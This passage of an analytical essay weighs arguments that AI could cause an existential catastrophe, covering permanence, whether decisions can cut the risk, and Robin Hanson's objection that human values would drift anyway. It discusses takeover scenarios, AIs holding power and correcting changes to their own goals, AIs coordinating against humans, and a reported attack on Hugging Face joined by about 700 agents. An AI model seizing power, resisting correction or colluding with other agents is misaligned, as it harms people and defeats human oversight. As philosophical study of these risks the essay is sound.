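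A writer can therefore replace the misalignment premise with a broader one: *AIs, or people using them, will cause the harm, and nobody will stop it.* This is at least as likely to be true as the original, since it covers everything the original did and more. But it makes the argument less specific. Someone who accepts the broader premise doesn't yet know whether to worry about engineers, generals or shareholders, and each case needs its own evidence.

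Garfinkel suggests that the original premise of misalignment still matters most in discussions of a sudden disaster in which AIs wipe out humanity, where it is usually central. As the harm becomes slower or less extreme, it becomes harder to tell whether misalignment matters, and the subject merges with more general questions about how societies govern AI. When a reader asked whether this was meant as scepticism about technical alignment research, Garfinkel replied that it was mostly an observation about how the world works.

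### Whether the loss can be permanent without a loss of power

Extinction is permanent by definition, so a survival version that predicts every human will die needs no separate premise about how long the harm will last. A version that predicts nearly everyone will die needs one, because the survivors' descendants might rebuild. The welfare and resource versions need one too, because people who are miserable or poor may not stay that way.

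Authors often define permanence by what humans can no longer do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, for example, defines disempowerment as permanent when people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. This definition refers to human power twice, in the harm itself and in the reason the harm lasts. Stix and colleagues measure an event's "persistence" by how hard the harm is to interrupt, which also depends on what people can do.

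Calling an outcome "loss of control" doesn't by itself establish that it is permanent. Stix and colleagues point out that the International AI Safety Report's definition implies there is no clear path to regaining control, whereas the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. An argument that starts from the European definition therefore needs a separate premise about how long the loss will last.

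Permanence is easy enough to state without human power. For example:

*People's welfare will fall far below its present level and will stay there for as long as there are people.*

This sentence is about how long a loss of welfare lasts, so it is true if people can't restore their welfare, and also if they could but never do.

Defending it is harder. The writer has to rule out two kinds of recovery. People might deliberately undo the damage, or conditions might improve without anyone planning it, as they eventually did for the descendants of early farmers. Over long periods, even a small chance of recovery makes a great difference. If the chance of recovery in each century is r, and it stays the same, then:

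chance that the harm lasts n centuries = (1 − r)ⁿ

If the chance of recovery is 1% per century, the harm has about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand, and a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a hundred thousand. A harm that lasted a thousand years would be terrible, but a writer who calls it permanent needs a reason to think that the chance of recovery is almost zero or will fall towards zero over time.

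One possible reason is that industry has used up the soil and the sunlight, which may make recovery impossible whatever anyone decides. Another is that AIs keep things as they are, for example by correcting any change in their own goals and preventing people from taking back farmland. Neither reason depends on humans having once steered civilisation. But the second requires AIs to remain in power for an extremely long time, so much of the support for permanence must then come from the premise about AI power.

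Bales gives a reason to doubt that AIs would always want to oppress people. They might do so while human resistance was a threat or human labour was useful, then leave people alone once they were so advanced that neither was true. This is most likely if the AIs' goals are limited. AIs that wanted every available resource would have less reason to give anything back.

The defence still refers to human inability, because people are among the things that might reverse the harm. But they need only lack the power to undo one particular loss. Londoners rebuilt their city after the Great Fire of 1666 without anyone choosing the long-run direction of humanity. An argument that nobody could rebuild after an AI catastrophe has to show that people would lack this ordinary kind of power, which the objector doesn't deny they have now.

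The value version can avoid most of this difficulty, because the expected value of the future after a takeover already accounts for any chance of recovery. The larger that chance is, the smaller the loss of expected value. If the loss is still large enough to be an existential catastrophe, the separate premise that it is permanent adds very little.

### What someone has to be able to change

Most people who warn about an AI catastrophe also want somebody to prevent it. They therefore assume that someone can affect the outcome, which might seem to reintroduce the premise that humanity collectively steers the future. If no generation can choose the future, there may seem to be little point in telling this one to choose a safer future.

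But preventing one outcome is much less than choosing among all of them. A passer-by who pulls a child out of a river has a large effect on the child's future without deciding what job the child will have or whom the child will marry. In the same way, people who prevented extinction could leave everything afterwards to competition and luck. The premise behind the advice can therefore be:

*Some decision that a person or group can make would lower the chance of the catastrophe.*

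The size of the effect is the difference between two probabilities:

effect of a decision = P(catastrophe without it) − P(catastrophe with it)

Suppose a law reduces the chance that AI kills everyone from 5% to 4.9%. With eight billion people alive, the law would prevent eight million deaths in expectation, even though the catastrophe would remain almost as likely as before and nobody who voted for the law would control the future of civilisation.

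Decisions of this size do happen. Stix and colleagues describe a California law, Senate Bill 53, that requires developers of the most advanced AI to identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. A company can also halt a project. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated the main model involved and restricted its own researchers' access to it. Both decisions had effects, though how much either reduced the risk is an open question.

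Particular decisions can also matter for a very long time. In the discussion of Garfinkel's note, a reader pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries. AI might make the effects of some decisions last even longer. If the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world combined, whoever had influenced its goals would have had an enormous effect on the future, even if the rest of humanity had no say.

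The objector's best reply is that competition cancels out such decisions. A band of hunter-gatherers that refused to farm didn't prevent the spread of farming, because its neighbours went ahead. If a company halts a dangerous project and there is a 90% chance that a rival completes it just as soon, the halt has only a 10% chance of making any difference. This is a serious problem for advice to a single company, but less so for a law that binds all the competitors in a country, or for an agreement among the few companies able to build the most advanced systems. Such an agreement is still far short of collective steering, and it may need to last only until better safeguards exist.

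Some researchers recommend much more demanding measures. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. In their view, the danger would remain even if alignment were solved, because an aligned system can still malfunction. They therefore want societies to hold this state in "perennial suspension" through emergency plans, tests, monitoring and limits on what AIs may do.

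Small yearly risks accumulate, which is a problem for people recommending safeguards that are meant to last. If the safeguards have a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, they have only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Keeping the chance of failure close enough to zero for that long would take cooperation across many generations, which is close to the collective steering that the objector says humanity has never managed. A writer can avoid the problem by recommending measures for the next few decades and admitting that later generations will have to take their own.

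The prediction that AIs will kill everyone could be true even if no law, company or person could change how likely that is, just as a doctor can correctly diagnose a disease that nobody can treat. Only the advice would fail, because there would be nothing useful to do. It is very hard to believe, though, that people lack even this limited influence. The history of farming gives reasons to doubt that anyone chose the overall result, but it doesn't show that no decision ever changed the chance of a disaster. Anyone who claims that no decision could change the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to explain why a law that stopped companies from building the most dangerous systems would make no difference.

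## Putting the objection to each restated argument

The no-prior-control objection fails against an argument that claims only that AI will kill people. An asteroid that hit Tokyo would harm the people it killed, even though nobody has ever controlled asteroids. But every restated argument claims that people will lose something because of AI, so a critic can still ask whether they had it and whether they would have kept it without AI.

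### Harm without earlier control

Philosophers often use a comparative account of harm, on which an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The asteroid harms people on this account because most of its victims would otherwise have lived for decades. Harm in this sense doesn't depend on who controlled what, or on how well off the person was before. If a clerk loses an application for a scholarship that the applicant would have won, the clerk has harmed the applicant, even though the applicant never had the money.

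The timing of a loss matters. A murderer deprives the victim of the years they would otherwise have lived, even though the victim would have died eventually. Similarly, if humans were going to lose something in a thousand years, an AI that takes it now deprives them of it for a thousand years.

A standard difficulty for this account is the non-identity problem, which concerns people who do not exist yet. Who gets born depends on who meets whom and when, and a technology that reorganises work and cities will change both. Suppose that people in 2150 have rather poor lives because of AI, but lives still worth living. Without AI, most of them would never have existed, and other people would have lived instead. AI has therefore not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so on the comparative account it has not harmed them.

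A writer can avoid this problem by comparing whole populations and claiming that the people alive in 2150 will have worse lives than the people who would have been alive then without AI. This argument no longer claims that AI harms any particular person born later, so those who think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody may not accept it. Claims about people who are already alive don't have this problem, which is one advantage of arguing from deaths in the next few decades.

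### Four questions for each good

For each good that an argument says AI will take away, a writer can ask:

1. Did humans have it?
2. Would AI reduce it?
3. Would it have fallen anyway?
4. Would the fall last?

The original objection is that humans did not have control of the future. An argument can survive this objection, as the scholarship shows, but it then depends entirely on a prediction about what people would have got without AI. If the good at stake would have fallen just as soon and just as far without AI, then AI makes people no worse off. If AI causes only a temporary fall, it may do terrible harm without causing an existential catastrophe.

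| Good | Did humans have it? | Would AI reduce it? | Would it have fallen anyway? | Would the fall last? | What becomes of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes | Yes, if AIs or people using them kill nearly everyone | Probably not for a very long time | Yes, if everyone dies or the survivors never recover | Fails |
| Welfare | Yes, very unequally | Disputed | Perhaps, for some people | Only given a further reason | Weakened |
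| Resources | Mostly. Many people have little except their labour | Yes, if AI does nearly all the work and few people own it | Perhaps, in a fast-changing economy | Only if people can't win them back | Weakened |
| Expected value of the future | Yes, so far as a good future was likely | Yes, if AIs would make a worse future than humans | Disputed | The estimate already allows for recovery | Returns as a dispute about the baseline |
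| Potential for steering | Perhaps | Yes, if AIs stay in power | Perhaps. The chance might have passed unused | Yes, if AIs stay in power | Returns as a dispute about the baseline |

The argument from survival is the simplest case. Every living person will die anyway, but other humans would normally outlive them, so a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone would take years from both the victims and the species. The argument's weak point is its prediction that AI would kill nearly everyone, and that prediction doesn't depend on whether anyone controlled the future beforehand.

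Whether AI would improve or worsen welfare is itself in dispute, as the disagreement between Kulveit and Davidson showed. Health also declined at times before AI, as it probably did for many early farmers, so a writer can't assume that it would have held steady without AI.

AI threatens wages more directly. Other machines might have replaced many workers too, though perhaps not all at once. The loss would last only if people found no other source of income, such as a tax on the owners of AI.

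Humans "had" the expected value of the future only in the sense that a good future was fairly likely, not as property. The argument therefore depends on comparing an AI future with a human one that nobody will observe. Humanity's potential to steer the future is even more uncertain, because humanity has never used it.

### Hanson's argument that human descendants would be unaligned too

The strongest new form of the objection comes from Robin Hanson, and it is about what humans would have kept. He starts from three assumptions:

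1. Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. In the next century or so, technological and economic change will become more than fifty times faster.

He concludes that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, and so will be unaligned with us even if nobody builds advanced AI. If this happens quickly enough, some of them will live at the same time as us, and we could come into conflict with people more powerful than we are.

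The speed matters a great deal. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson, defending the argument, says that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years 20,000 years ago, about every 1,000 years a few centuries ago, and about every 15 years now. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, suggests ten doublings as a rough measure of how long values might take to become very different. Ten doublings would take about 150 years at today's rate, but only about three years at fifty times that rate.

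Those three years are too short for the new values to come from one human generation replacing another. Either adults would have to change their minds extremely fast, or most of the new agents would be something other than ordinary humans. Hanson has written a book about one possibility, "ems", which are minds copied from human brains and run on computers. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson also accepts that people's ability to adapt limits the speed of change, and when asked who "people" are, says he means whoever dominates the economy.

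An economy that had to wait for biological humans to adapt might never become fifty times faster. Assuming that speed may therefore already mean assuming AI, or something very like it, and anyone who makes this assumption about a future without AI has to explain where else the growth would come from. Carlsmith makes the related point that a "future without AI" is not an especially clear category.

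Hanson's forecast has also become less smooth. He told Daniel Faggella, in *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, that humanity is losing its ability to adapt, and that without a radical change of course the current world order will probably collapse and a more adaptive one will replace it. People after a collapse might have different values from ours, but they would probably be too poor and too few to change as fast as he first described.

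### How far human values can drift

In the discussion under *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, a reader doubted that human values would drift arbitrarily far without further technology. The values of humans 150,000 years ago, people today and even Hanson's ems did not seem all that different to this reader on an absolute scale. The reader then found that Hanson had written in support of what looked like Garfinkel's position, and that Paul Christiano had taken the same side as the reader.

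Garfinkel, however, did not accept Hanson's main thesis. Hanson had written that machines which outcompete humans for jobs would not make value drift much worse, because human culture can already express a very wide range of values. Garfinkel answered that human biology creates at least very strong biases towards certain values, and that AIs need not share them. AI is then a natural concern for anyone worried about future agents with very different and bad values. Garfinkel questions whether humanity ever had control, but agrees with people who fear AI on this point.

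Garfinkel also doubts that changing values drove much of history. Early farmers did not take up farming because they had come to approve of slavery or to mind disease less. Their values did change, but largely because their circumstances had changed. Garfinkel guesses that without changes in technology and the economy, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. If so, societies can change enormously while people keep wanting many of the same things, and Hanson's evidence about changing cultures is weaker evidence about changing values.

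Hanson and his critics also count values differently. Talking to Katja Grace, Hanson describes a ladder of abstraction. Someone may value a particular song, or hip hop, or music, or anything complex and expressive in the way music is. A value near the bottom of the ladder may disappear in a few years, while one near the top may last as long as people do. Hanson complains that he knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz tells him that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock of the modern world and see much good in it. Hanson replies with a list of things the Greek would mind, such as people neglecting the gods and talking back to authority, but the Greek could mind these things and still see much good.

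Biology limits how far human values drift only as long as people keep that biology, and genetic engineering or brain emulation could alter it. With both technologies, values might drift nearly as far as Hanson expects even without AI. But people with ordinary brains in 2150 will probably still want food, friends and children who outlive them.

### Whether human descendants would kill older generations

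Hanson extends his comparison to survival. If AIs would be far less aligned with us than human descendants would be, then those descendants must be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations, even when culture is changing very fast. He asks readers how sure they are of that.

For ordinary humans, I'd-be-surprised-otherwise confidence seems reasonable, and Hanson supplies some of the evidence.

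*AI is Acceleration* points out that descendants have always grown more capable than their living ancestors, until they could win most conflicts with them, and have changed their values even when the ancestors disapproved. Yet people in their forties, who could easily overpower people in their eighties, mostly pay for their pensions. In one exception, Red Guards in China's Cultural Revolution, many of them students, killed teachers and other elders, but even they killed only a small part of the older generation.

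Young people usually love some old people and expect to become old themselves, which gives them reasons for restraint that AIs may lack. Hanson thinks that law and social pressure will restrain AIs as they restrain people, but Carlsmith replies that Hanson takes too much for granted, since those protections may not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. The historical evidence is also limited, because Hanson imagines a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years would bring at current rates, and no human society has been through that.

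A reader of Carlsmith's essay draws another argument from Hanson, that AIs would not unite against humans. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a team. AIs planning a violent takeover would also have to tell other AIs, any of which might expose them. A second reader answered that this assumes many of the AIs are reliably aligned. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, is a reason not to rely too heavily on AIs failing to cooperate. The argument is about whether AI would kill people, and it is equally strong whether or not human values drift.

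Suppose human descendants are as likely as AIs to kill everyone, with a 5% chance for each. If AIs would do it in 2040 and human descendants in 2140, AIs would still cut short the lives of nearly everyone alive today. A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* made the point more sarcastically, asking whether people should be fine with murder in the next decade because their values won't last forever. Another reader defended Hanson, who does not expect murderous AIs. He may be right, but then his case against the survival version depends on what AIs will be like. The drift of human values adds almost nothing to that case, so the objection fails.

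### Welfare, property and people who never had much

Changing values do not by themselves make anyone hungry, ill or lonely. People with strange values may live very well by their own standards, and by most of ours. But value drift does threaten older people's wishes about the world around them. A grandmother who wants her village to keep its religion may be disappointed with or without AI. A welfare version of the argument that counts such wishes has to subtract the disappointments that would have happened anyway, while one about food, health and company can ignore most of them. This weakens the objection but does not defeat it, because a collapse of the kind Hanson now expects could lower welfare in all these respects.

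Hanson hopes that older minds could retire to some margin of a fast-changing economy and live off their investments, but he says this is far from certain. He also concedes that a single AI that suddenly outgrew everyone else would be less likely than a whole world of changing agents to respect the property of obsolete humans. So by his own account, at least one AI scenario is worse for property than the human baseline.

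Another reply is that most people in history had very little wealth or power, so a future in which most people have little would be nothing new. But how much people lose depends on what they would otherwise have had, and fast growth makes that very different from what their ancestors had. When the economy took 1,000 years to double, it grew by about 2% in thirty years. At today's rate, the economy quadruples in that time.

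Poor people in the past also had things that AI might take away. A peasant with no money and no vote could still grow food, and the landlord needed the harvest. The reply is stronger against the claim that losing resources would be an *existential* catastrophe. If poverty has been the normal human condition, a permanent return to it would destroy most of the future's value only if people would otherwise have escaped it for good.

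### Carlsmith's reply, and the value of the future

Hanson's argument weakens the value version most. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of bias. They think that AIs are more likely than future humans to murder people and seize property, and more likely to want things that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims and attributes the extra fear of AIs to partiality towards one's own group.

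Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have something like human values. But Carlsmith's main reply grants that human values may drift too. If future humans, even without AI, would create a world that we would consider worthless after careful thought, then someone who cares about the value of the future has a second problem besides AI, and so a reason to "exert more control" over the future. Carlsmith adds that this concerns only the goal of a good future, and does not affect the goal of not killing everyone.

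Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not make the future more Greek. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad of whatever gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that we had failed to stop them. A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad of how the future turned out. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reflection played much part in changing values. If he is right, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after reflection, and we seem to have little reason to want to be in their position.

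Carlsmith is uneasy about controlling what future people value, and credits Hanson with noticing the problem. Hanson also fears that a civilisation determined to prevent change would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. He would rather have very strange descendants who spread across a million galaxies.

The reply works against anyone who concludes that AI is nothing to worry about. It doesn't restore the loss that the value version claims, though, because if the human future was going to be nearly worthless, AI has little left to spoil. Take the two futures used earlier, a good one worth 100 and a poor one worth 10, with the good one 5% likely after a takeover. If p is the chance of the good future without a takeover, then:

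fraction of value lost = (90p − 4.5) ÷ (10 + 90p)

| Chance of the good future without a takeover | Value lost in a takeover |
|---|---|
| 50% | 74% |
| 20% | 48% |
| 5% | None |

The lower of the thresholds Greaves suggests requires a catastrophe to destroy at least half of the future's value. By that threshold, the takeover is a catastrophe only if the good future was at least about 21% likely without it. Someone who accepts all of Hanson's assumptions could easily think the good future was less likely than that.

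One common reason for expecting misaligned AIs to ruin the future is also a reason to expect less of a future under human control. In the next essay of the same series, Carlsmith explains the idea that value is fragile, meaning that two sets of values can agree about everyday cases but disagree in extreme ones. Classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, give much the same everyday advice. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it. An AI or a human with nearly the right goals could go wrong in the same way. Hanson takes Yudkowsky and Soares to argue that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. That argument would also apply to human minds, since evolution shaped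 them.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about humans, and expects that a great many of them would do far better than an AI with worthless goals. That seems right to anyone who trusts other people, but it is a judgement about p, which nobody has a good way to measure. So the objection still applies here as a dispute about the baseline, and a writer who relies on the value version has to defend an estimate of how well humans would have done.

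### If humanity could have steered

Hanson's argument raises the same problem for potential for steering, and adds another. If values change a lot every few generations, it is unclear whose choice counts as humanity's. One generation could fix the future only by overruling those that follow. Hanson asks Grace why descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do, and imagines people in 1960 deciding what every later computer could be like. They would probably have decided badly, because they would have learned little about computers without building them.

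He also suspects that most people would prevent large changes if they could see them coming, and gives nuclear power as an example of a useful technology that people turned down. If humanity had gained the power to steer its future, it might have used that power mainly to keep things as they were.

A reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* is more hopeful. This reader agrees that aligning AIs would not solve the problem of drifting values, but thinks philosophy might eventually show which changes in values are worth having. Since we have perhaps a billion years, it would be worth working on the question for more than ten years before letting evolution take its course. An AI takeover that ended this inquiry would be a great loss if people would have used the time well, but would destroy little or no human potential if they would have drifted anyway or frozen everything in place.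 The objection can therefore rest on the claim that humans were never going to steer the future well, rather than the claim that they never steered it.

### Every generation dies and is replaced

A remaining reply is that replacement is normal, since every generation dies and its successors run the world as they please. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson argues that AIs would be successors of the same kind. He says that culture now shapes human behaviour more than DNA does, and that people are passing their culture, including friendship, music and law, on to AIs. In his view, that makes AIs our descendants, and natural selection does not favour fighting one's descendants. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would forbid leaving Earth in case space dwellers one day outnumbered those who stayed.

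But children do not normally kill their parents to inherit. A thirty-year-old killed by AIs loses perhaps fifty years that they would have had under ordinary replacement. Hanson allows that it might make sense to take one's own side once Earth people and space people both exist, and people alive today may well exist at the same time as very capable AIs. An appeal to natural selection does not settle much either, since natural selection would also disfavor contraception.

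Hanson also uses "descendant" very broadly. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* extends it to novels and to computer viruses that can change their own copies, though few people would give up their house to a virus. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are, among other things, those that inherit more of our features, so it matters how much AIs inherit from us. One reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that raising children works because the human brain constrains what they learn, and that today's AIs imitate people without any such constraint. Another thinks the imitation has worked so far and could keep working.

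The reply is much stronger when nobody dies early. If people had fewer children over several centuries, the last humans died old and content, and AIs carried on with science, music and friendship, humanity would end without anyone losing years of life. Whether that future would be worse depends largely on whether the AIs could feel anything. Hanson suggested to Grace that customers who cared about this would pay extra for AIs with real experiences. Grace thought that, for servants at least, customers might prefer AIs without them.
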